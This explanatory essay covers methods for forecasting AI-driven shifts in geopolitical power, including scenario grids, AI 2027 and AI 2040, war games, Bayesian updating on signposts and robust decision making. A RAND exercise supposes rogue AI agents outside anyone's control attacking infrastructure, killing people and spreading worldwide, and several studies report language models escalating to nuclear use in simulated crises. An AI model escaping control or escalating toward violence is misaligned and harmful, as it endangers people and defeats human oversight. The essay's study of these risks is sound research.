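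In one scenario, many companies develop AGI and a coalition of democracies comes out ahead. This depends on the United States continuing to lead in research and talent, American firms and agencies adopting AGI quickly, and AGI helping defenders about as much as attackers. A forecaster can use these conditions as signposts. If leading researchers began to leave American laboratories, or firms stopped making money from AI, the forecaster would have reason to doubt the scenario years before its predicted outcome.

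The eight futures combine two paths of AGI development with four outcomes. Either one actor leads development or several race closely. AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. When one actor leads, the four futures are American leadership, Chinese dominance, a coup carried out with AGI, and a war that ends development.

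Pavel and colleagues conclude that the degree of centralisation is crucial to the outcome. Their grid can't show this, because each of the four outcomes appears in both rows. Their better evidence is that interviewees regularly brought up centralisation, but they acknowledge that most of the people they interviewed were AI experts, who may have focused on technical matters.

Because the outcome is one of the axes, Pavel and colleagues knew each ending before they looked for a path to it. This is a good way to find out what an ending would require, but not how likely it is. Two of the eight futures favour the United States, but that does not imply a one-in-four chance of such an outcome. The writers deliberately chose extreme outcomes and assumed from the start that AGI was possible and would be transformative. The grid leaves out any future in which AGI arrives and hardly changes the balance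 of power.

### One detailed story

Writing a single detailed story makes the author decide who does what, and when. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, for example, follows a fictional American company that automates AI research while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which summarises the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

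In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately leave each side able to destroy the other's computing power, much as in the sabotage-based deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. If all of this happened, a single state would be unlikely to keep a large enough lead to produce half of world output.

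The AI Futures Project calls the plan mainly a recommendation. It doesn't expect governments to adopt the deal, but it predicts what would follow if they did, so the story is partly a conditional forecast. If 2029 passes without a deal, those predictions will remain untested.

The group writes at this length because it believes most AI policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to describe, plausibly and in detail, how they would succeed. An author filling in a grid can simply answer "yes" to an international treaty, but an author writing a story has to say who inspects the data centres, what happens when an inspector finds undeclared chips, and whether the other side believes the explanation.

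But a single scenario leaves out other possible futures. The AI Futures Project partly makes up for this by comparing its plan with four alternatives. Still, a ministry that prepared only for the events in *AI 2027* would have planned for faster progress than occurred in 2025, according to the team's own grading.

### The price of detail

Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the steps before it. The chance that all ten happen is:

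0.8^10 = 0.107

That is about 11 per cent. A reader who found every step believable could easily think the whole story likely. Each step would have to be 93 per cent likely for the whole story to have an even chance.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The combined event can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension, but the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the combined event and 0.14 per cent for the suspension.

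Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The forecasters who read about Poland had a reason for the break in relations, while the others had to think of one. Long scenarios contain many such reasons. Each added cause makes the next event more convincing, but it also makes the whole scenario less likely because one more thing has to happen.

Critics can misuse the same arithmetic. A ten-step story about catastrophe may have an 11 per cent chance, but other stories could end the same way. Five mutually exclusive stories with a 5 per cent chance each would give their shared ending a 25 per cent chance. A critic can also make any forecast look improbable by splitting its steps without adjusting their probabilities. Splitting each 80 per cent step into two equally likely halves should leave the total at 11 per cent, with each half at about 89 per cent. If the critic gives every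 half 80 per cent instead, the total falls to 1 per cent.

### What imagining futures does to experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports experiments on whether scenario exercises improve forecasts. Experts estimated the chances of several broad futures for Canada, including Quebec leaving the country, and for Japan. They worked through detailed scenarios of how these futures might come about. The exercises led them to assign higher probabilities to the futures they had imagined, so that their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent.

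The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters. They could see how nearly every scenario might happen, so they raised their estimates. Their forecasts became less accurate, largely because the dramatic changes they had imagined didn't occur. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, could more easily dismiss scenarios that didn't fit it.

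Requiring the answers to add up to 100 per cent only partly corrects the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 20 per cent chance of leaving Canada and an 80 per cent chance of staying. After the exercise she says 40 and 75 per cent, a total of 115. Scaling these down gives about 35 and 65, so her estimate of the chance of secession has still risen from 20 to 35 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec.

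Defenders reply that scenarios are meant to direct attention, not to assign probabilities. People ignore futures that seem strange, and a vivid story makes them pay attention. Pavel and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Paul Schoemaker went further in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), arguing that scenarios use one mental error, the tendency to find detailed stories convincing, to counter another, overconfidence. In his experiments, working with scenarios could lead business students to widen the ranges in which they expected a quantity to fall.

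Both sides can be right, because scenarios can reduce overconfidence and also make unlikely outcomes seem likely. An expert who was sure that the American share of world output in 2045 would be between 24 and 28 per cent might benefit from a scenario in which it reached 45 per cent. But she would be wrong to treat that outcome as likely because she could picture it. Tetlock's results are a problem mainly for exercises that end by asking for probabilities, but readers form impressions of how likely a scenario is even when a report gives no numbers.

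As a precaution, forecasters can write down probabilities before reading the scenarios and later change them only for reasons they would have found convincing without the story. Another precaution is to have one group build the scenarios and a different group estimate the probabilities.

### Roles, moves and adjudication

Whoever writes a scenario decides what every government does, but in a game different people with different goals make those decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 runs of the game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. The game is about the race to build very advanced AI, and it usually has four teams, two playing states such as the United States and China and two playing technology companies.

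Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research. It doesn't know what the other teams are doing that turn, and it can keep its own choices secret. Research moves a team up a *technology tree*, a chart of which advances depend on which. Each team also has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

A facilitator then uses the scores and personal judgment to decide what happens when, for example, a government tries to nationalise a company or a team releases an AI that may not be safe. This is called *adjudication*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators varied somewhat in how they made these decisions.

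RAND's "Day After" exercises need much less adjudication. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

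RAND wrote both turns in advance, so the players' advice in the first doesn't determine what happens in the second. Every group faces the same crisis, which makes the runs easy to compare, but the exercise can't show whether a response would have worked. In Intelligence Rising, the players' actions have consequences, but these depend on what a facilitator believes about the world.

### What kept happening

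In games of Intelligence Rising, teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and they tended to side with their home states. Espionage was widespread. Agreements were hard to reach and often involved deception, and governments usually had to impose them. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

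Someone might take these patterns as evidence about real states, especially since at least 39 of the 43 games included players with expert knowledge. But the rules could have produced several of them:

| What recurred | Rule that may have encouraged it | How to test this |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread espionage and cyberattacks | Every team has a score for cyber power | Remove the score and see whether teams still spy |
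| Slow, reactive governments | Each team gets only two policy actions a turn | Allow four actions |
| Several teams finishing together | All teams move at once and climb the same technology tree | Give one team a long head start |
| Losers using force | Teams have their own conditions for winning and a score for hard power | Reward only results that all the teams share |

In 2023 the designers added a chart of possible policies to the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their analysis. If governments acted earlier in those games, the rules probably explain at least part of their slowness in the others.

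The 43 games also provide less evidence than 43 independent observations would. The same three people helped design the game, ran all the games in the analysis and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. Only 17 of the games had written reports, and they relied on memory for much of the rest. Running the games made them more worried that a race could lead to direct military conflict. If their own rulings made conflict more common in the games, part of what they learned reflects their existing beliefs.

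Patterns that match later events deserve more weight. American companies and leaders in the game often disagreed over autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the same issue. Such a disagreement was fairly predictable, because Google employees had protested against Project Maven in 2018. The outcomes also differed, since teams in the game usually reached an agreement but the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

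The most consistent concern in Robot Insurgency was who had carried out the attack, which is unsurprising because the organisers withheld the answer and made handling the uncertainty one of the players' decisions. The players' responses are more informative. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in shutting down networks. Smith and colleagues found that, because a government couldn't easily do both, players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

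Only 17 of the 50 participants in those four runs were current or former government officials, and 11 of those officials played in the same run. The others were analysts, most of whom would never have to make such a decision. RAND has since run larger sets of exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident.

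In another RAND scenario, China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have reached it and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought so wanted more aggressive action, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were readier to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. These results fit the models in which what a state believes about coming second determines whether it attacks, but they don't show which beliefs real leaders will hold.

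The earlier estimate for the running question included a 40 per cent chance that rivals would seriously try to stop a leader on course to produce half of world output. The military action in Intelligence Rising is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it gives little reason to change the estimate. Raising it to 45 per cent would only lower the chance that the third condition holds from 80 to 77.5 per cent.

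### Language models as players

Games with human players are expensive to run, but language models can play thousands. If something happens in 40 per cent of games, 43 runs measure that rate to within about 15 percentage points, and 1,000 runs to within about 3. However, the extra runs only make researchers more certain about how the models play, which may differ from how presidents would act.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first systematic tests. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from a fixed list of actions that ranged from negotiating to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models in a neutral setting, after an invasion and after a cyberattack, and scored each action by its severity.

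All five models escalated to some degree, even in the neutral setting, and sometimes suddenly. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models simulated the same teams of experts. The two groups agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed with the instructions they received. The simulated discussions also had much less disagreement than the real ones, which matters because a sceptical colleague may be one of the things that stops a real government from escalating.

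A 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at CSIS gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended much more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, so a researcher who used only one model could have mistaken its tendencies for a feature of the crisis. The same year, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter greatly reduced escalation in the game designed by Rivera and colleagues with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make.

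Newer models haven't reliably escalated less than older ones. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and no model ever surrendered. The rules again had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

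No people played Payne's game for comparison. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly found that officials and officers in American war games from the Cold War were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even in play. Those games differed too much from Payne's for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a good reason not to substitute models for leaders when estimating the risk of nuclear war.

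The models' behaviour would matter more directly if leaders asked them for advice. Forecasters would then need to know which model each side uses, what instructions it has, and whether anyone in the room is likely to disagree with it.

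## Combining the evidence and revising the forecast

A forecaster can answer the running question with one number by multiplying the chance that AI able to do most remote work exists by 2035, the chance that one state then gets on course for more than half of world output, and the chance that its rivals fail to close the gap. The inputs below are illustrative estimates that an informed person could have made in late 2026, not measurements.

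| View | AI can do most remote work by 2035 | One state gets on course | Rivals fail to close the gap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 31.5% |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Earlier sections suggested a 7 per cent chance that one state gets on course and an 80 per cent chance that its lead survives its rivals. Combined with a 60 per cent chance that the AI arrives in time, those figures give 3.4 per cent, which is close to the middle view. But in the middle view, the chance of very fast growth is 36 per cent instead of 15, and the chance that rivals stop the leader is 50 per cent instead of 20. Two people can therefore roughly agree on the final estimate while disagreeing about most of the probabilities behind it, and the same news could change their estimates by very different amounts.

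The fast view is demanding because giving one state an even chance of getting on course requires believing that very fast growth is about 70 per cent likely and that the rest of the world has a two-in-three chance of lagging behind for long enough.

The table leaves out cases in which the AI doesn't exist by 2035 but one state's share of world output still passes half, either because the AI arrives late and spreads fast or because of a ruinous war. If the chance of this is 1 per cent when the AI doesn't exist by 2035, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the middle view, for a total of about 5 per cent, and 0.8 points to the slow view, raising it from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent. Sceptics who reject the main story therefore have reason to examine these other routes to the same outcome.

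### Where the disagreement comes from

The fast view's 31.5 per cent is 63 times the slow view's 0.5 per cent. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 4.5 for the AI arriving, 10 for one state getting on course, and 1.4 for rivals failing to stop it, and these factors multiply to 63.

A *sensitivity analysis* shows how much an answer changes when an input changes. Replacing only the middle view's estimate of getting on course with the fast view's raises the answer from 4.5 to 15 per cent. Replacing only the estimate for the AI's arrival gives 6.8 per cent, and replacing only the estimate for rivals gives 6.3. Of the 18 possible combinations of the inputs in the table, only four give an answer above 10 per cent, and all four include an even chance of one state getting on course.

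Research on how AI capability turns into economic power would therefore narrow the disagreement most, if researchers can learn something about it before 2035. Even certainty that the AI would exist by 2035 would raise the middle view's probability to only 7.5 per cent, although much of the public debate is about when AGI will arrive.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND describes some of this research, in which he and Salman Ahmed mapped the capabilities a state needs to turn AI into power. He expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to gain dominance from AI, because they will still depend on others for resources, parts and markets. That is a reason to lower the chance that one state gets on course. But he also expects emerging powers to fall further behind, because none of them has the full combination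 of chips, money, talent and energy, and that is a reason to raise it. Chorev gives no number for either expectation, so the mapping is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing between 0.05 and 0.5.

The factor for rivals is small because the figures in the fast and slow views happen to be similar, so it doesn't show that rivals' responses are unimportant. If the leader's chance of keeping its lead were only 10 per cent in the slow view, this factor would be 7 instead of 1.4, and the whole gap would be 315-fold.

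### Beliefs that go together

A forecaster can multiply the three probabilities even if they aren't independent, because each one applies only if the earlier conditions hold. Problems arise when the forecaster combines several views.

Suppose she gives the fast view 20 per cent of the weight, the middle view 50 and the slow view 30. Averaging the three final answers gives 8.7 per cent. Averaging each column of the table first and then multiplying gives 0.54 × 0.19 × 0.54, or 5.5 per cent. The higher figure is correct, because averaging by column keeps the same weights at every step. If AI that can do most remote work exists by 2035, the fast view has probably been right about other things too, and its weight should rise from 20 to 33 per cent. With the updated weights, the chance that one state gets on course is 26 per cent instead of 19.

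Nearly three-quarters of the 8.7 per cent comes from the fast view, although that view has only a fifth of the weight. So even someone who thinks the fast view is probably wrong has to estimate how likely it is to be right.

A forecaster can also inadvertently use the same evidence for more than one input. For example, METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is a reason to expect capable AI sooner. To decide whether it should also raise the chance that one state gets on course, the forecaster can imagine already knowing that the AI arrived in 2033. The finding would no longer help predict the arrival date, but it might still suggest that a leader's AI can improve faster than rivals can copy it. The forecaster can use the finding again only for that reason. A high score on a programming test would usually give no further reason to raise that chance once the arrival date was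 known.

Sources can also repeat one another. Five articles about the study at Anthropic count as one piece of evidence, and ten experts who formed their opinions by reading *AI 2027* provide far less evidence than ten who formed theirs independently.

### Updating on a signpost

Suppose a forecaster who starts at 5 per cent chooses this signpost: by 2038, one state's economy has grown at least 6 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's for three years running, at constant prices and exchange rates. She thinks it would appear with a probability of 0.6 if one state is pulling away towards half of world output in 2045. It might not appear even then, because the surge could come after 2038. Otherwise she gives it 0.15, since a building boom or a lead that later fades could produce the same figures. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

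(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.174

It may be easier to think of 1,000 possible futures. The answer is yes in 50 of them, and the signpost appears in 30 of those. The answer is no in the other 950, and the signpost appears in about 142 of those. The signpost therefore appears in about 172 futures, and the answer is yes in 30 of them, or about 17 per cent.

If a signpost is four times as likely to appear when the forecast event is going to happen as when it is not, seeing it raises a 5 per cent forecast to about 17 per cent. The estimate more than triples, but the event is still more likely not to happen. The signpost would have to be 19 times as likely to raise the forecast to 50 per cent.

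If 2038 passes without the signpost, the estimate should fall to 2.4 per cent. A forecaster who would raise her estimate on seeing a signpost but wouldn't lower it on missing one is being inconsistent. This is a good reason to give every signpost a deadline, because without one the forecaster has no set date for counting it as missed.

The risk of mistaken reports weakens the update. If there were a 10 per cent chance of believing that the signpost had appeared when it hadn't, perhaps because of faulty growth statistics, the estimate would rise only to 12.5 per cent. Counting related signposts separately exaggerates the update. A forecaster who treated booms in output and tax revenue as independent, each four times as likely if one state was pulling away, would raise her estimate from 5 to 46 per cent. Because tax revenue would have risen anyway once output did, she should have raised it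 only to 17 per cent.

### Five signposts and how they mislead

A useful signpost has a threshold that nobody has crossed yet. "One state has most of the world's AI computing power" would be useless, because the United States already had about three-quarters of it in 2025. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Signpost | What it bears on | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| By 2031, AI completes 80 per cent of a fixed sample of week-long office projects, chosen by outsiders, for no more than a person would cost | Whether AI can do most remote work by 2035 | The sample may leave out work that depends on dealing with colleagues |
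| By 2034, no model available abroad has matched the leading state's best for 18 months | Whether one state gets on course | A rival may be hiding a better model, or a slightly worse one may be good enough for most firms |
| By 2036, one state builds chip factories in a median of under 18 months | Whether one state gets on course | Looser planning rules could be the cause, or officials could count extensions as new factories |
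| By 2038, one state has outgrown the rest of the world by 6 points a year for three years | Whether one state gets on course | Building data centres counts as output before the AI in them earns anything, and a slump elsewhere widens the gap |
| By 2043, a state halts training at a rival's main data centres for a month, and two independent investigations confirm who did it | Whether rivals close the gap | The attack may have happened because the leader was further ahead than anyone outside knew |

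A government's attack on the leader in AI could push the forecast either way. A successful attack slows the leader down, but a government that takes such a risk presumably believes, perhaps from secret intelligence, that the leader is about to become dominant. A forecaster should decide in advance which effect she expects to be larger. Otherwise, she will be tempted to interpret the news as support for what she already believed.

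Dramatic events are often poor signposts for updating a forecast. Predd, Chessen and Smith designed each of their exercises around a crisis that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI, such as a company's claim to have reached AGI. This works well for starting a discussion among officials, but the claim is weak evidence for a forecast because a company looking for investors or government support has a reason to make it whether or not it is true.

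Forecasters and governments should also write down what they will do when a signpost appears. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this for AI companies' safety policies, which name triggers such as a dangerous capability. It calls for companies to publish the reasoning that leads from a trigger to a response, and to include outside measures of AI's effects on society as well as technical measures. If nobody knows how the others will respond, each expects little joint action and so invests too little in preparing for it.

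### Acting without a reliable probability

A ministry deciding whether to build its own data centres can't wait for forecasters to settle a 63-fold disagreement. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, calls this kind of problem *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the outcomes are, what causes them, or how to judge whether they are good.

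Popper warns that a probability can hide how uncertain a forecast is. Junior staff usually know how unreliable their evidence is, but the summaries they send upwards leave most of that out, and turning the evidence into a number may remove even more. A minister who hears "5 per cent" doesn't learn that one analyst said 0.5 per cent and another 31.5 per cent, and he may feel more in control of the future than he is.

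Popper proposes looking instead for a *robust* plan, one that does well compared with the other options across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. One way to compare plans is by their *regret*, the difference between how well a plan turns out and how well the best available plan would have turned out in the same future.

The example is again a middle-sized country that could rent AI from American companies. The figures are invented and show gains or losses as a percentage of national income.

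| Plan | Suppliers compete | The United States bans foreign sales | AI progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | +10 | −10 | +1 | 16 |
| Build its own | +3 | +6 | −5 | 7 |
| Rent, with open models as a fallback | +8 | +2 | 0 | 4 |

Renting with a fallback is not the best plan in any scenario, but it never does badly. It does 2 points worse than plain renting if suppliers compete, and 12 points better if there is a ban. If the chance of a stall is 20 per cent, the fallback does better than plain renting on average whenever a ban is more than about 13 per cent likely. The government's advisers could well agree that the likelihood is above 13 per cent, even if they never agree on an exact figure.

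*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a computer-based version of this approach. Analysts test a strategy against very many possible futures and identify the conditions under which it fails. They then change the strategy to make those failures less damaging and test it again. The purpose is to improve the decision rather than the prediction, so people with different assumptions can sometimes agree on what to do. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) also recommends using several models instead of trusting one. Work on AI is not yet this thorough, and *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes most AI scenarios so far as "much more illustrative than comprehensive".

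The result still depends heavily on which futures are included. If nobody had thought to include a ban, plain renting would have had zero regret. As Popper points out, a plan with zero regret can still end badly if every alternative was worse.

A robust plan also needs rules for changing course. Popper wants planners to choose the signals and the responses before they start, and to write them as "if–then" statements. The country in the example might decide to move its tax office and hospitals to open models within six months if Washington begins to require licences for sales to allies. Most governments have some idea of a fallback, but they tend to work it out only once their first plan is failing.

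### Freedom of Action and AGI Rideout

RAND's September 2026 paper on "Freedom of Action", *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (Chessen, 2026), applies similar reasoning to American strategy. Chessen argues that the proposed strategies for superintelligence all rest on unresolved assumptions and that each tends to fail in its own way. He says the United States should build the ability to choose among them, because committing too early or too late would rule some of them out.

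Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the seven strategies. The last column gives the assumption that seems to matter most for each.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress everyone else's | One country can gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep it |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group that includes China | Rivals can share control and check on one another |
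| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, phased releases and incident reports | Society can absorb AI accidents and recover |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | Countries are able to restrain themselves together |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Controls and force can stop a determined rival |
| Continuity of society | Build self-sustaining settlements protected against AI | Nothing else has worked, but some people can survive out of AI's reach |
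| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid improvement produce safety | Holding AI back is more dangerous than building it |

The paper groups the unresolved assumptions into five questions: how close dangerous AI is, whether people can live alongside it, whether countries can agree to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress another country's programme. A low estimate for the running question is only a modest reason to doubt Dominance, since a state might gain a decisive advantage through cyber or military power without producing half of world output.

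While these questions remain open, the paper recommends spending on things that several strategies need. These include better knowledge of what AI systems at home and abroad can do, technology for verifying agreements, reformed security agencies, and emergency plans. For instance, a moratorium and co-development both require verification. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks Washington is pursuing something close to acceleration and would have to spend a lot of money to change that.

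The AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, starts from a similar uncertainty but takes a more definite position. Frelinger and Mueller compare the AI race to shooting uncharted rapids, where staying upright matters more than speed. The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could disarm it, so its leaders might have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. By the late 1960s, both had weapons that could survive an attack, which gave their leaders time to think. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to gain similar time by making its AI industry resilient, so that a misjudged move by either side is less likely to lead to war.

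AGI Rideout does tolerably well whether the United States or China is ahead, and whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2049. It does less well if AI itself is the main danger. Frelinger and Mueller don't aim to restrict the pace of progress, and they think the government has only a limited ability to influence it. If the government has more influence than they think and dangerous AI is close, riding out the transition could forgo the chance to stop it. Another RAND paper, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), argues more broadly that because leading experts disagree so much about AI's future, policy should aim above all to help society withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

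### What it costs to keep options open

Flexibility may have more drawbacks than its supporters sometimes suggest. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) advise governments to avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well later. They say this approach would use taxpayers' money rather than hold back innovation. But their own institute, LawAI, concedes that some safety measures do hold back innovation, so the claim applies only to the policies they selected. A government that stuck to those policies might lack the stronger ones it later needed.

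Delay can also harm people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die without major advances in medicine, so from their point of view even a high chance of catastrophe may often be worth accepting. Under many of the parameter settings tested, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly. The calculation includes only people who already exist. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction.

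A more basic objection is that choosing some options rules out others. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* argues that a country could not feasibly switch from a global moratorium to seeking a strategic advantage. Switching the other way may also be hard, because rivals that a country has spent years trying to dominate will doubt that it now wants a mutual halt. The paper also argues that cooperative development could work if there are more than 20 years left, but it favours a moratorium or a bid for advantage on short timelines. A government that waits to find out how much time it has may therefore lose the time it needed for cooperative development.

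Waiting also depends on a clear warning coming in time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a disaster costing a country 50 per cent of its income. Strict limits would prevent the disaster but cost 2 per cent of income. The country could impose them now, or spend 0.5 per cent on preparing them and impose them only after a warning. If a warning is 90 per cent likely to precede the disaster, preparing and waiting costs 1.2 per cent on average, less than the 2 per cent cost of acting now. If a warning is only 50 per cent likely, waiting costs 3.1 per cent. The two plans cost the same when the chance of a warning is about 73 per cent.

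Chessen recognises part of this problem in warning about committing too late, but nobody can say how late is too late without a view on how fast AI will progress. A government therefore still needs to forecast under deep uncertainty, though it may need to estimate the chance that it will get a usable warning before one state dominates, rather than the chance that one state will dominate in 2045. That question is narrower, and the thresholds in these examples show roughly how accurate the answer has to be.

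### Judging someone else's forecast

1. What would prove it wrong, by what date, and according to which source?
2. Which definition of AGI or transformative AI does it use?
3. Does it get from capability to power by argument, or by assumption?
4. Does it allow for what rivals would do, and for what they would do if they believed the forecast?
5. How far does the answer move if you replace the most doubtful input with a sceptic's figure?
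6. Has the forecaster counted the same evidence twice?
7. How have this person and this method done on similar questions over a similar number of years?
8. Who paid for the work, and would they gain if people believed it?
9. What would make the forecaster lower the estimate, and by how much? Someone who can't answer this probably won't revise it when the evidence changes.
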